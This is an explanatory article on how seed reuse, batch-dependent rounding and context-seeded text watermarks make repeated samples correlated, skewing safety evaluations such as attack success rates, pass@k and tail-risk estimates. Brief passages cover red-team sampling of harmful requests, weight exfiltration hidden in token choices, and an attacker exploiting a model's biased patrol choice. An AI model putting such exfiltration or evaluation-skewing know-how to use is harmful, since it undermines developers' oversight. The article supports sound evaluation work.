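# How pseudorandom and deterministic decoding affects safety evaluations based on repeated sampling

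## What repeated-sampling evaluations measure and what they assume

Repeated sampling is a common way to test the safety of a language model. The evaluator sends the model the same prompt many times and counts how many responses show an unwanted behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for a crime. Language models pick their words partly by chance, so a behaviour can be absent from one response and present in the next. The fraction of responses with the behaviour estimates how often it occurs for that prompt.

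If a model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt 1% of the time, an evaluator who samples 100 responses with new random numbers each time will see one failure on average. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or roughly 63%. But if the software resets its random number generator to the same starting value, the seed, before each request, all 100 responses will be identical and provide only as much information as one. The evaluator will see 0 failures in 100 with probability 99%, and 100 in 100 with probability 1%. The estimated failure rate is still correct when averaged over many possible seeds, but the chance of catching the failure drops from 63% to 1%.

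### From prompt to response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, splits the production of each token into two steps. First, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and everything written so far. Then a program called the sampler chooses one token according to those probabilities. The two steps repeat with the chosen token added to the text. Apart from rounding effects, the same text always produces the same probabilities, so all the intended chance comes from the sampler.

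A sampler uses a random number to choose each token. Suppose that after a harmful request, the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.09 and "Sure" 0.01. The sampler assigns each token a range as wide as its probability, so "Sorry" covers 0 to 0.90, "I" covers 0.90 to 0.99 and "Sure" covers 0.99 to 1. It then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains that number. A draw of 0.37 gives "Sorry", and a draw of 0.994 gives "Sure". The draw is the only random step, because the number drawn determines the token.

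Sampling a 300-token response uses 300 random numbers. The response is therefore a function A(x, r), where x is the prompt and r is the list of random numbers. The failure probability p is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour when r is freshly drawn at random. Every evaluation discussed below estimates p, or a quantity computed from it, by generating responses with different lists r.

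The sampler's settings change p. Temperature, written T, flattens or sharpens the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example, a temperature of 2 raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to about 7.4%, while a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.012%. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most probable token. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature 0, and requires no random numbers. Other settings exclude less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold. In the example, either k = 2 or a threshold of 0.95 would exclude "Sure" entirely. A measured failure probability therefore applies only to a model with particular sampler settings, and Beckers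 treats different settings as effectively different models.

Greedy decoding should return the same response every time, but in practice it often does not. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to computer arithmetic. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the other requests a server is processing. In the paper's example, a recipe continues with "eggs" at probability 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A tiny numerical shift reverses the ranking, after which the two texts can diverge. An evaluator who sees varied answers at temperature 0 may mistake them for samples from the model's distribution. They are not, because rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen but will not make a 1% token beat a 90% one.

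### Four uses of repeated sampling

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. One of its simplest forms is to send the same harmful request repeatedly until a response complies. Evaluators report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful response within a stated number of attempts. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) re-examined an earlier finding that varying the decoding settings produced more successful attacks than greedy decoding. It sampled 49 responses per prompt from each of 49 settings and found that the increase came from using high-randomness settings and counting an attack as successful if the best of many responses succeeded, not from varying the settings as such.

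Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses succeeds or, in a safety evaluation, that at least one fails. The measure comes from code generation, where a program either passes its tests or does not. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the standard estimator as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of responses drawn (at least k), c is the number that succeed, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In a safety evaluation, c counts harmful responses, so one harmful response in 100 gives an estimate of 0.10 for k = 10. *Leak@k* (2025) applies this to unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and estimates the probability that at least one of k responses still leaks that knowledge.

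Self-consistency checks use agreement among responses as a measure of confidence. The evaluator, or the application itself, samples several lines of reasoning for one question and picks the most common final answer. That answer is considered more trustworthy if nine responses in ten agree on it than if the responses vary widely. Some methods for detecting made-up facts likewise flag questions on which the responses disagree.

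The last use of repeated sampling is to estimate rare failure rates. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, define the risk of a single query as the probability that the model's output is harmful. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (wording meant to defeat safety training). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Rare failures matter at scale because, at a million queries a day, a failure probability of one in a million means one harmful output a day on average.

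### The assumption they share

All four treat the responses as independent draws from one distribution. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, state this outright for applications that read several responses per prompt. In symbols, the probability of obtaining the responses y₁ to y_K together must equal the product of their separate probabilities:

P(y₁, …, y_K | x) = P(y₁ | x) × … × P(y_K | x)

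An evaluation that reuses one randomly chosen seed can still draw each response from the right distribution. But the responses are not independent, because one response determines all the others, so their joint probability is no longer the product of their individual probabilities.

The proof in *Leak@k* that the pass@k estimator is correct on average assumes that the responses are independent. If c of the n responses are harmful, the probability that k of them picked at random are all harmless is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), whether or not the responses are independent. The proof then sets the average of this ratio equal to (1 − p)^k, which assumes k independent draws, each with probability p of being harmful. If all the responses share one seed, the chance that k of them are all harmless is 1 − p for any k. For p = 1% and k = 10, the estimator then averages 1%, while the true pass@10 is about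 9.6%. The plain failure rate is still correct on average when the seed is reused.

Evaluators seldom check whether responses are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls independence "an assumption to justify, not a property conferred by counting more tests", and warns that 2,000 positively dependent responses can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials. The assumption is plausible for coin tosses if the mechanism is stable and each toss starts afresh. Zhao lists many ways it can fail for language model services, such as earlier turns of a conversation shaping later ones, or requests sharing caches, retrieved documents or server routes. The sampler's random numbers can also break independence, which is easy to overlook because the transcript does not record them.

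### True randomness, pseudorandomness and reuse

True random numbers come from physical processes such as electronic noise. Software mostly uses pseudorandom generators instead, which are deterministic programs that expand a short seed into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. Running the same generator again from the same seed reproduces the same sequence.

It may seem that an evaluator should distrust a deterministic source from the outset. The theory of pseudorandomness gives a precise reason not to. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines a generator G as pseudorandom if no efficient test can tell its output from true randomness. For every efficient test D, the difference

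| Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1] |

must be negligible, where s is a random seed and r a truly random sequence as long as the output. ("Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the seed gets longer.) The two sources may be very different underneath. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2^64 different sequences, a vanishing fraction of all the sequences that a 300-token response could use. The definition asks only that no feasible computation notice.

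An evaluation is a feasible computation, so it can be used to test a pseudorandom generator. Suppose that for some prompt the model failed noticeably more or less often with pseudorandom numbers than with true random ones. Anyone could then feed the sampler a sequence of unknown origin and use the judge's verdict on the response, harmful or harmless, as the test result. This would distinguish the two sources, which by definition no efficient test can do. Goldreich proves the general version, that any efficient randomized procedure keeps its behaviour when a pseudorandom sequence replaces its coin tosses. Prompts on which the two sources differ may still exist, but the theorem implies that finding one is infeasible.

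The guarantee holds for 100 responses as well as for one if each response has its own independently chosen seed. Goldreich's proof starts with all truly random samples and replaces them one at a time with pseudorandom ones. If the all-random and all-pseudorandom sets differed by some amount δ, then two neighbouring steps would differ by at least δ/100. Those two steps would yield a test that distinguishes a single pseudorandom sample from a truly random one, which the guarantee for one response rules out. The proof requires the samples to be independent. If all 100 responses share one seed, they are not independent, and checking whether two of them match is enough to distinguish them from truly random responses.

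An evaluator can also seed the generator once and let it run through all 100 responses. The whole evaluation then counts as one randomized procedure fed by one long sequence, and the guarantee covers it. Fixing a seed for repeatability is therefore harmless unless the generator goes back to the start of the sequence before each response. An evaluation needs fresh randomness, meaning random numbers, true or pseudorandom, that no other response in it has used. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026) documents one way to keep seeds apart in parallel work. Each training run used eight simulated environments at a time and gave each one the run's base seed plus the environment's own number from 0 to 7. The base seeds were spaced eight apart.

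Commonly used random number generators do not strictly meet the theorem's condition. Goldreich warns that they have at best passed a set of statistical tests, which does not guarantee that they will work in a new application. The case for trusting them is empirical. *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results* (Antunes, 2025) tested seven generators on four tasks, 30 times each: an epidemic simulation, two programs that learn to read handwritten digits, and one that learns to balance a pole. Three widely used generators, Mersenne Twister, PCG and Philox, gave statistically indistinguishable results on all four. A deliberately bad generator, which fails 125 of the 144 tests in a standard battery, shifted the epidemic's peak, cut accuracy in one of the digit programs from about 97.5% to 94.4%, and scored 9 on the balancing task, where the good generators scored around 300. Two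 generators of middling quality matched the good ones on the first three tasks but scored only about 72 on the balancing task, so the quality needed depends on the task. This evidence is indirect, because none of the tasks involved a language model. However, PyTorch, a standard library for running language models, uses Philox to generate random numbers on graphics processors, and generator quality is an unlikely source of error in a sampler of that kind.

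Seed reuse is more likely, and it can be partial. An evaluator who spreads 100 requests evenly over ten seeds gets only ten distinct draws, so the chance of catching the 1% failure is about 9.6%. Responses can also share randomness without having identical text. If two similar prompts both assign "Sure" the last hundredth of the line from 0 to 1, the number 0.994 selects "Sure" for both, and both responses fail, although their wording may differ later. The outcomes are then correlated, meaning that one helps predict the other.

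Some samplers reuse random numbers by design. They use a pseudorandom function, which computes a random-looking value from a secret seed and an input and, as Goldreich emphasises, always assigns the same value to the same input. Several text watermarks (hidden statistical signals that mark text as machine-made) replace fresh randomness with such a function, using the provider's secret key as the seed and some of the preceding tokens as the input. This is called context-seeded sampling. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* that, under two common watermarking rules, every response to a given prompt begins with the same token if the key is unchanged. A better pseudorandom function would not prevent this, because even a perfectly random function has only one value per input and so supplies new randomness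 only when the context is new.

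## Finding out how the system under test draws its tokens

Before counting failures, an evaluator needs to know where the random numbers behind each response come from and whether two responses can receive the same numbers. An evaluator who runs an open model can find this in the server software's configuration, but one who tests a commercial model through an API, the interface programs use to send it requests, depends on what the provider publishes.

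*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design that most samplers share. The software feeds a seed and a counter into a pseudorandom generator and increases the counter by one with each token. Ollama and Hugging Face's library then pick a token as in the earlier example, where each token is assigned a range between 0 and 1. vLLM, a popular program for serving open models, uses Gumbel-max sampling, which adds random noise to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest result. Both methods draw from the same distribution and are deterministic for a given seed. An evaluator has to find out when two requests can have the same seed and counter.

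### Temperature 0

Responses under greedy decoding often differ because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model computes many long sums for each token, and a graphics processor splits them into blocks that it adds separately.

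How it splits them depends on the batch, the group of requests the server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* identifies varying batch size as the largest source of the differences. SGLang is another server for open models, and its developers measured the effect on the small model Qwen3-8B with 50 trials per test. One prompt repeated at varying batch sizes gave three or four distinct outputs, depending on which of three software libraries did part of the computation. In a harder test, they batched prompts cut from one long text at different lengths, and one of these prompts gave 18 distinct outputs.

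Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by fixing the size of the blocks, so that a sum runs in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, each SGLang test gave the same output in all 50 trials. However, SGLang ran about 34% slower on average with two of the three libraries, and an earlier version from the company Thinking Machines Lab ran 61.5% slower. SGLang's guarantee holds for a model on one processor or split across two, and larger set-ups need further changes. vLLM also offers batch invariance, but guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and the same version of the program.

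Without batch invariance, the mix of answers at temperature 0 depends on the server's other traffic. In the earlier recipe example, sampling at temperature 1 would pick "eggs" and "butter" about equally often. With greedy decoding on a quiet server, the batch may never change, and then all 100 responses continue with the same word. On a busy server, the ratio could be almost anything. A changed word can lead to text whose most probable continuation is harmful, so this variation sometimes exposes a failure. But the share of responses that fail in this way depends on the server's load that day, so it does not estimate p.

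### A seed that nobody chose

According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current engine, V1, sets the seed to 0 unless the user gives another value, so separate runs give consistent results even at temperatures above 0. An evaluator who has not set a seed may wrongly assume that there is none. The user cannot switch the seed off, because vLLM can spread its work over several processes, and for some techniques these must all sample the same tokens.

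The default seed causes no problem within one run, because the generator starts once and continues through all the requests. It can cause problems when an evaluator combines runs. For example, a team might collect 1,000 responses to one prompt by starting vLLM with its default settings on ten machines and sending the prompt 100 times on each. All ten machines then start from the same seed and can produce the same 100 responses. If the failure probability is 0.1%, 1,000 independent responses would include at least one failure with probability 63%, but 100 would do so with probability only 9.5%. Repeating an evaluation on another day with the same seed can also reproduce the same responses, so a matching failure rate doesn't independently confirm the first result. Giving each run its own seed solves both problems.

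Rounding can hide the reuse of random numbers. By default, vLLM does not guarantee that two runs with the same seed match word for word, because requests may be batched differently. If the order of requests changes, some random numbers may go to different requests. Even when two responses receive the same numbers, rounding can shift the probabilities slightly, which occasionally moves the boundary between two tokens past the number drawn and changes the token chosen. The two texts then diverge. An evaluator who searches only for exact duplicates may find none and conclude that the randomness was fresh, even though many responses began with the same words because they were sampled with the same numbers.

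One way to make vLLM's scheduling repeatable is to turn off its use of separate processes. However, the model then runs inside the evaluator's own script, and vLLM resets that script's random state. If the script later picks jailbreak templates at random, it will pick the same ones on every run. vLLM uses separate processes by default partly to prevent this.

### Seeds for each request and each copy of the model

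Many servers accept a seed with each request. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the sampler hashes that seed to compute its noise, and the same prompt and seed always return the same response at any temperature. This is the best available setup for repeated sampling if the evaluator sends 100 different seeds, because the responses are then independent and repeatable.

Some software chooses seeds by a rule, so evaluators need to read the rule. verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning, has an optional mode meant to make two training runs match bit for bit. Hu, Huang and colleagues explain in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* that in this mode each request gets a base seed, 42 by default, plus the number of the replica (one of several copies of the model running side by side) that handles it. The mode resets the generator to that seed before every request.

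Two identical prompts on the same replica therefore receive the same random numbers. With eight replicas, an evaluator who sent one prompt 100 times in this mode would get at most eight distinct responses. If the first run uses seeds 42 to 49, changing the base seed from 42 to 43 for the second run gives seeds 43 to 50, only one of which is new. Spacing the base seeds eight apart, as in the reinforcement-learning study described earlier, prevents the overlap between runs but not the repeats within each run.

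Hu and colleagues recommend the mode only for debugging, for checking that a code change has no side effects, and for research. It lowers throughput by 10–30% even without a reward model, the separate model that scores responses in training. It also does not make agents reproducible when they take several turns and call outside tools, because the tools take varying amounts of time and requests reach the server in a varying order. The seeds still apply to every request, so an evaluator of such agents could end up with runs that are neither identical nor independent.

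### Random numbers computed from the text itself

Context-seeded sampling computes each token's random number from the key and the words just before it, whereas with an ordinary seed the number depends on the token's position. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version built on Gumbel-max sampling, in which the pseudorandom function supplies a separate noise value for every candidate token. With the key fixed, repeating a prompt at any given temperature always produces the same output, and the user has no seed to change.

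Some watermarks of this family are less rigid. TextSeal switches at random between two keys as it writes, which brings back some variety. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, does so through tournament sampling, which the next section explains. Instead of replacing the random numbers, "green-red list" schemes use the key and the context to select a set of favoured tokens and raise their probabilities. This changes the failure probability itself, which is a different problem from correlated responses. An evaluator therefore cannot tell which problem to expect just from a provider's announcement that it uses a watermark.

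People who run open models decide whether to add a watermark. Google's *SynthID* documents a version of SynthID-Text for Hugging Face's Transformers library. The operator supplies a list of secret keys and sets the length of the token groups that the pseudorandom function reads (Google suggests 5). The watermark acts after top-k and nucleus sampling have removed the less probable tokens, and it skips groups that have already occurred in the recent text. For vLLM, the PyPI package *vllm-sbw* adds a different kind of watermark, which adjusts the model's scores before sampling. In either case, the evaluator can check the configuration to see whether a watermark is on.

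### How watermarks reached commercial models

Google began watermarking first, announcing in May 2024 that SynthID would mark text in the Gemini app and on its website (Google DeepMind, 2024). By August 2026, InfoQ (2026) described the system as part of Gemini's production infrastructure, and Information Age reported that Google marks most of its AI-generated text. Because there may be exceptions, anyone testing Gemini through an API still has to check whether the watermark applies there.

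For other companies, the push came from the European Union. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-detectable form. The Act calls for marking methods that are "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust". Souverain (2025) points out in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that these criteria are hard to turn into measurable tests for text watermarks, because the methods vary so much and change so fast.

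The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills in some of the detail, and its first section covers the providers' duties, including those for text. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have judged the Code adequate, so signing it gives providers a predictable way to show that they comply. The law firm PLMJ lists signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks among the Code's measures. Metadata is of little use for text that people copy and paste, but a watermark in the choice of words is copied along with the text. Information Age reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the rules, with an exception for very short text. These requirements do not oblige a provider to draw its random numbers from a key and the context. That was an engineering choice, attractive because it can leave the probability of each single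 token unchanged on average over keys.

Anthropic has explained its choice in the most detail. *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text in which a key and "a few words that come before" determine which word the model picks, in place of an arbitrary random number generator. The article compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit, instead of throwing dice. The comparison works for one game, whose players would notice no difference, but repeated sampling is more like many games, and two games that start at the same digit have exactly the same rolls. With the watermark, the key and the recent words determine the starting point, so responses that share both also share the pseudorandom values.

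Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2, the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models from version 4.5 on, and the older Opus 3 as the models covered. The watermark is present in Anthropic's apps and API and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. An evaluator of a current Claude model should therefore expect the watermark by default.

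According to a footnote to the list, text from six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes temperature, top-p (the threshold for nucleus sampling) or top-k from the default. A study that compares failure rates at several temperatures on one of these models may therefore be changing the source of randomness along with the temperature. In August Anthropic was still working on watermarks for models it had released earlier, and those models now have them. Someone who tested Opus 4.5 in the spring of 2026 and repeats the test in December may therefore be using a different sampler, even though the model and its name are the same.

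OpenAI applies its text watermark more narrowly. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 5 October 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and describes a phased approach. *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports that eligible output from ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex in the EU would carry the watermark within weeks. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the system is called textGrain and that API customers anywhere can opt in. An evaluation through OpenAI's API should therefore be free of the watermark unless the customer opted in. But two teams testing the ChatGPT app, one in Paris and one in New York, may be testing different samplers.

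Meta's researchers published TextSeal and released its code, but this doesn't prove that Meta's products use it. InfoQ mentions only Meta's marks on images, audio and video.

### What providers have not published

Anthropic has not said how many words "a few" is. The number controls how often the same context recurs across separate responses. If the sampler uses the previous two tokens, common phrases will repeatedly produce the same pseudorandom values, even in responses on unrelated subjects. If it uses the previous ten, this will happen mostly near the start of responses to the same prompt, or in stock passages such as a standard refusal. Anthropic also has not said, in either of its two accounts, how often the key changes or whether all customers share one.

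The company also has not said whether the watermark is on during the safety evaluations it reports in the system cards published with new models. Those evaluations may use fresh randomness, while outsiders who try to reproduce them through the API get the watermarked sampler. The company and the outsiders could then measure different failure rates for the same prompt even if neither made an error, because the failure rate under a single fixed key can differ from the average over all keys.

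Evaluators can ask the developer how the system draws its tokens. Anthropic has promised more technical guidance, and it already gives some independent researchers access to its watermark detector. Running the detector on an evaluation's transcripts would show whether they carry a watermark, if they are long enough, but it would not reveal the context width or the schedule of keys. If the developer does not disclose those, evaluators must rely on statistical tests of the responses.

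### Seeds recorded so that others can check

Some systems, by contrast, record the seed. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where the customer signs a request that fixes the software, the type of graphics processor, the decoding rule and the seed. An operator runs the model and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the response. For a limited time, anyone may challenge the result. A committee of verifiers then repeats the computation and votes on whether its output matches the operator's byte for byte. If it doesn't, the operator loses deposited money. Because rounding differences would make an honest operator look dishonest, the platform allows only one type of processor per request and uses batch-invariant routines.

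Rinberg and colleagues use a known seed to detect theft of a model's weights. An intruder who controls a server could smuggle the weights out by hiding them in the choice of words in ordinary responses. Knowing the seed makes this much harder, because the seed and the model together leave few tokens that an honest server could have produced at each step. A second, trusted computer recalculates each step and estimates how likely the observed token is, allowing for rounding. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the responses could otherwise have carried, slowing the theft by a factor of more than 200.

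Both systems can give each response its own seed, and a verifier can still recompute every response. Reuse is easiest to check in systems of this kind, because the evaluator can count the distinct seeds in the records. The evaluator then needs to establish only who chose the seeds and when. If an operator could try several seeds and keep the response it liked best, the records would still verify, but the measured failure rate would be wrong.

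### When the model is asked to be random

Apart from how the program picks tokens, researchers have also studied whether models can make random choices in what they write, for instance when a prompt tells them to pick a number. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to act as a security patrol and choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. They repeated the request in 1,024 independent calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70.0% of the time and server D 0.1% of the time. An attacker who noticed this and always attacked server D would succeed in 99.9% of attempts, compared with 75% if the model had chosen each server equally often.

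Better random numbers would not have helped, because the model's own probabilities favoured server C and a sampler with fresh randomness reproduces that preference. The sampler can also be at fault when the model is not. A model could give each server exactly 25%, and a sampler with a reused seed would still send the patrol to the same one every time. A reused seed can also stop a remedy for the model's bias from working. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found that models choose more evenly if they first write out a random string and then work out their choice from it. The variety in that string comes from the sampler, and in their experiments every call had a different seed. If all calls shared one seed, the model would write the same string and make the same choice each time.

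## How randomness seeded from context makes separate responses agree

With context-seeded sampling, two responses that reach the same few words under the same key get the same random numbers for the next token. How often separate responses agree depends on how the sampler turns those numbers into a token and how often the responses reach the same words.

### Gumbel-max sampling step by step

The sampler combines the last h tokens (the context, where h is often 4) with the key to compute a number ξ (xi) between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. In the version by Sander and colleagues, the program multiplies the key and the ID numbers of the candidate token and each context token by different large primes. It then adds the results, scrambles the digits of the sum and scales it to lie between 0 and 1. Because each position in the context has its own prime, the same tokens in a different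 order give different values of ξ.

The model gives each token a probability π. The sampler computes ξ^(1/π) for every token and picks the token with the largest result. An improbable token has a large exponent 1/π, which shrinks a ξ below 1, so the sampler picks the token only if its ξ is very close to 1.

Suppose that after a harmful request the model has two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal, with probability 0.95, and one that begins a compliant answer, with probability 0.05. If ξ is 0.60 for refusal and 0.90 for compliance, the scores are 0.60^(1/0.95) ≈ 0.58 and 0.90^(1/0.05) ≈ 0.12, so the model refuses. If ξ for compliance is 0.99 instead, its score is 0.99^(1/0.05) ≈ 0.82, so the model complies. Nothing else in the choice is random, so an evaluator who sends the prompt 100 times will see 100 refusals in the first case and 100 compliant answers in the second.

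Averaged over keys, the model still complies exactly 5% of the time. The chance that the refusal score falls below a value y is y^0.95, and the compliance score has density 0.05 × y^(−0.95) at y. Their product is 0.05 for every y, so integrating from 0 to 1 gives a compliance probability of 0.05. Sander and colleagues prove this for any number of tokens. They also show that the rule is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise, −log(−log ξ), to each log-probability and choosing the token with the largest sum. vLLM's ordinary sampler does the same, so the watermark changes only the source of the noise.

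The provider does this because the chosen tokens tend to have high values of ξ, which anyone with the key can recompute. When the sampler picks a token of probability 0.05, its ξ averages about 0.95, compared with 0.5 in text written without the key. For a chosen token of probability 0.95, the average is only 0.51, so near-certain tokens are almost no help in detection. Detection works because the key influences which tokens are chosen, and that influence also makes separate responses agree.

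Seeding from context can also make a single response loop. If the same four tokens occur twice, the sampler computes the same numbers both times and tends to pick the same next token. SynthID-Text and vLLM avoid this by drawing the token with true randomness whenever a context has already occurred in the response. With this safeguard, a Gumbel-max watermark with one key uses true randomness only at these repeated contexts.

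### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, on which the watermarks in Gemini and Claude are based, keeps some true randomness at every step. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call its method tournament sampling and illustrate it with three layers:

1. The sampler draws eight candidate tokens from the model's distribution with true randomness. The same token may appear several times.
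2. From the key and the last four tokens, it computes three scores for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is 0 or 1.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score survives, and a random choice settles ties.
4. The four survivors meet in new pairs, which the second score decides. The third score decides the final pair, and the winner becomes the next token.

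Only the scores depend on the key, so two responses with the same context have the same scores but different candidates, and can end up with different tokens.

In the refusal example, if compliance scores 1 and refusal scores 0, one layer raises the probability of compliance from 5% to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, because compliance wins if at least one of the two candidates is compliance. If the scores are reversed, both candidates must be compliance, so the probability falls to 0.05² = 0.25%. If the scores are equal, the probability stays at 5%. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so the average probability is still exactly 5%. But an evaluator who repeats one prompt under one key sees only one of the combinations.

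More layers leave less randomness. If three layers in a row favour compliance, its probability rises from 5% to about 34%. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 layers, which usually moves the probability in a two-way choice close to 0 or 1. They acknowledge that the scheme somewhat reduces the diversity of responses to the same prompt, though by less than Gumbel-max sampling does at equal detectability.

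*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) explains why Gumbel-max sampling is deterministic and tournament sampling is not. It derives both rules by making the watermark as detectable as possible while limiting how far it may distort the model's distribution. If the limit applies only to the average over keys, the best rule always gives the same text for a given prompt and key, as Gumbel-max sampling does. If the limit applies to each key separately, some randomness has to remain, and one such limit gives a layer of the tournament.

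### Three meanings of "distortion-free"

Developers call both schemes distortion-free, but the term has several meanings. Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Step-wise:** averaged over keys, each single token has the probability that the model gave it.
- **Weakly distortion-free:** averaged over keys, each complete response has the right probability.
- **Strongly distortion-free:** averaged over keys, any set of several responses has the right joint probability.

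Let P(y) be the model's probability of a response y, and Q_k(y) its probability when the sampler uses key k. For N responses that share a key, the strong version requires

P(y₁) × … × P(y_N) = average over k of [Q_k(y₁) × … × Q_k(y_N)].

Repeated sampling needs this third property. In the refusal example, two independent responses have a 0.05² = 0.25% chance of both complying. With Gumbel-max sampling and a shared context, either both comply or neither does, so that chance is 5%.

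Most published claims that a watermark is distortion-free concern the first two levels. Sander and colleagues use the term for single tokens, and most of their experiments leave out the safeguard against repeated contexts because repeats are rare with contexts of three or more tokens. Dathathri and colleagues configure SynthID-Text for the second level. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines the term for a single call to the model. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that repeated responses are independent just because a watermark is described as distortion-free.

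Dathathri and colleagues compared user ratings on about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and the thumbs-up rates differed by only 0.01%. This is good evidence that single responses keep their quality. But ordinary quality tests like this one compare average ratings, so they cannot show whether two responses to the same prompt are more alike than they should be.

Wu and colleagues tested this. With one response per prompt, distortion-free watermarks made no significant difference to quality. They then generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared the average quality for each prompt with and without a watermark. For translation, they measured quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. Two runs without a watermark differed by 0.77 points on a typical prompt, but a Gumbel-max run differed from an unwatermarked one by 5.64. Averaging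 100 responses did not remove the key's random effect on quality, because the responses shared the same key.

### Why the third level fails when keys collide

A key collision occurs when two sampling steps use the same key and the same context. Wu and colleagues prove that no detectable watermark can be strongly distortion-free if key collisions occur.

Suppose two responses reach the same point with the same key k and the same context. Let p be the model's probability for some token, and q_k the probability that the sampler picks it under key k. The first level requires the average of q_k over keys to be p. The sampler picks the token in both responses with probability q_k², so the third level requires the average of q_k² to be p². The variance of q_k is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which is p² − p² = 0, so q_k equals p for every key. The key then doesn't affect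 the choice, so a detector can't tell that it was used.

Gumbel-max sampling is at the other extreme, since q_k is always 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues measure distortion by how much probability a key moves between tokens on average. For Gumbel-max sampling, this is 1 minus the sum of the squared token probabilities, or 0.095 in the refusal example. One tournament layer moves only about 0.024, but it also gives the detector a weaker signal.

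The theorem does not apply if the provider avoids collisions, for instance by using a new key for every response. But the detector must then test a text against every key. If a test with one key wrongly flags 1% of human texts, testing 10 keys flags 9.6% of them and testing 100 keys flags 63%. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but misses more watermarked text.

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use one long list of random numbers and start each response at a random place in it. As long as no part of the list is used twice, a set of responses is indistinguishable from a set of ordinary ones. But with 10,000 starting places and 100 responses to one prompt, there is about a 39% chance that at least two responses start at the same place and are therefore identical. A longer list makes such repeats rarer but makes the watermark harder to detect. Wu and colleagues leave open whether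 a scheme could have an unlimited supply of keys.

### Identical until a context repeats

The theory does not establish how often collisions happen in practice. Although a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 possible four-token contexts, collisions in repeated sampling start with the first token. Guo and colleagues studied the Gumbel-max watermark built into version 0.30 of vLLM. By default, this watermark computes its numbers from the last four tokens of the response. At the start of a response, the software fills the missing places with a padding symbol, so every response begins with the same context.

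The first token of every response has the same context, four padding symbols, so the sampler uses the same random numbers. The prompt is also the same, so the model gives the same probabilities and the sampler picks the same token. The second token then has the same context and preceding text in every response, so it matches too. Each later token matches for the same reason until a four-token sequence recurs within the response. The sampler then switches to true randomness, and the responses can diverge.

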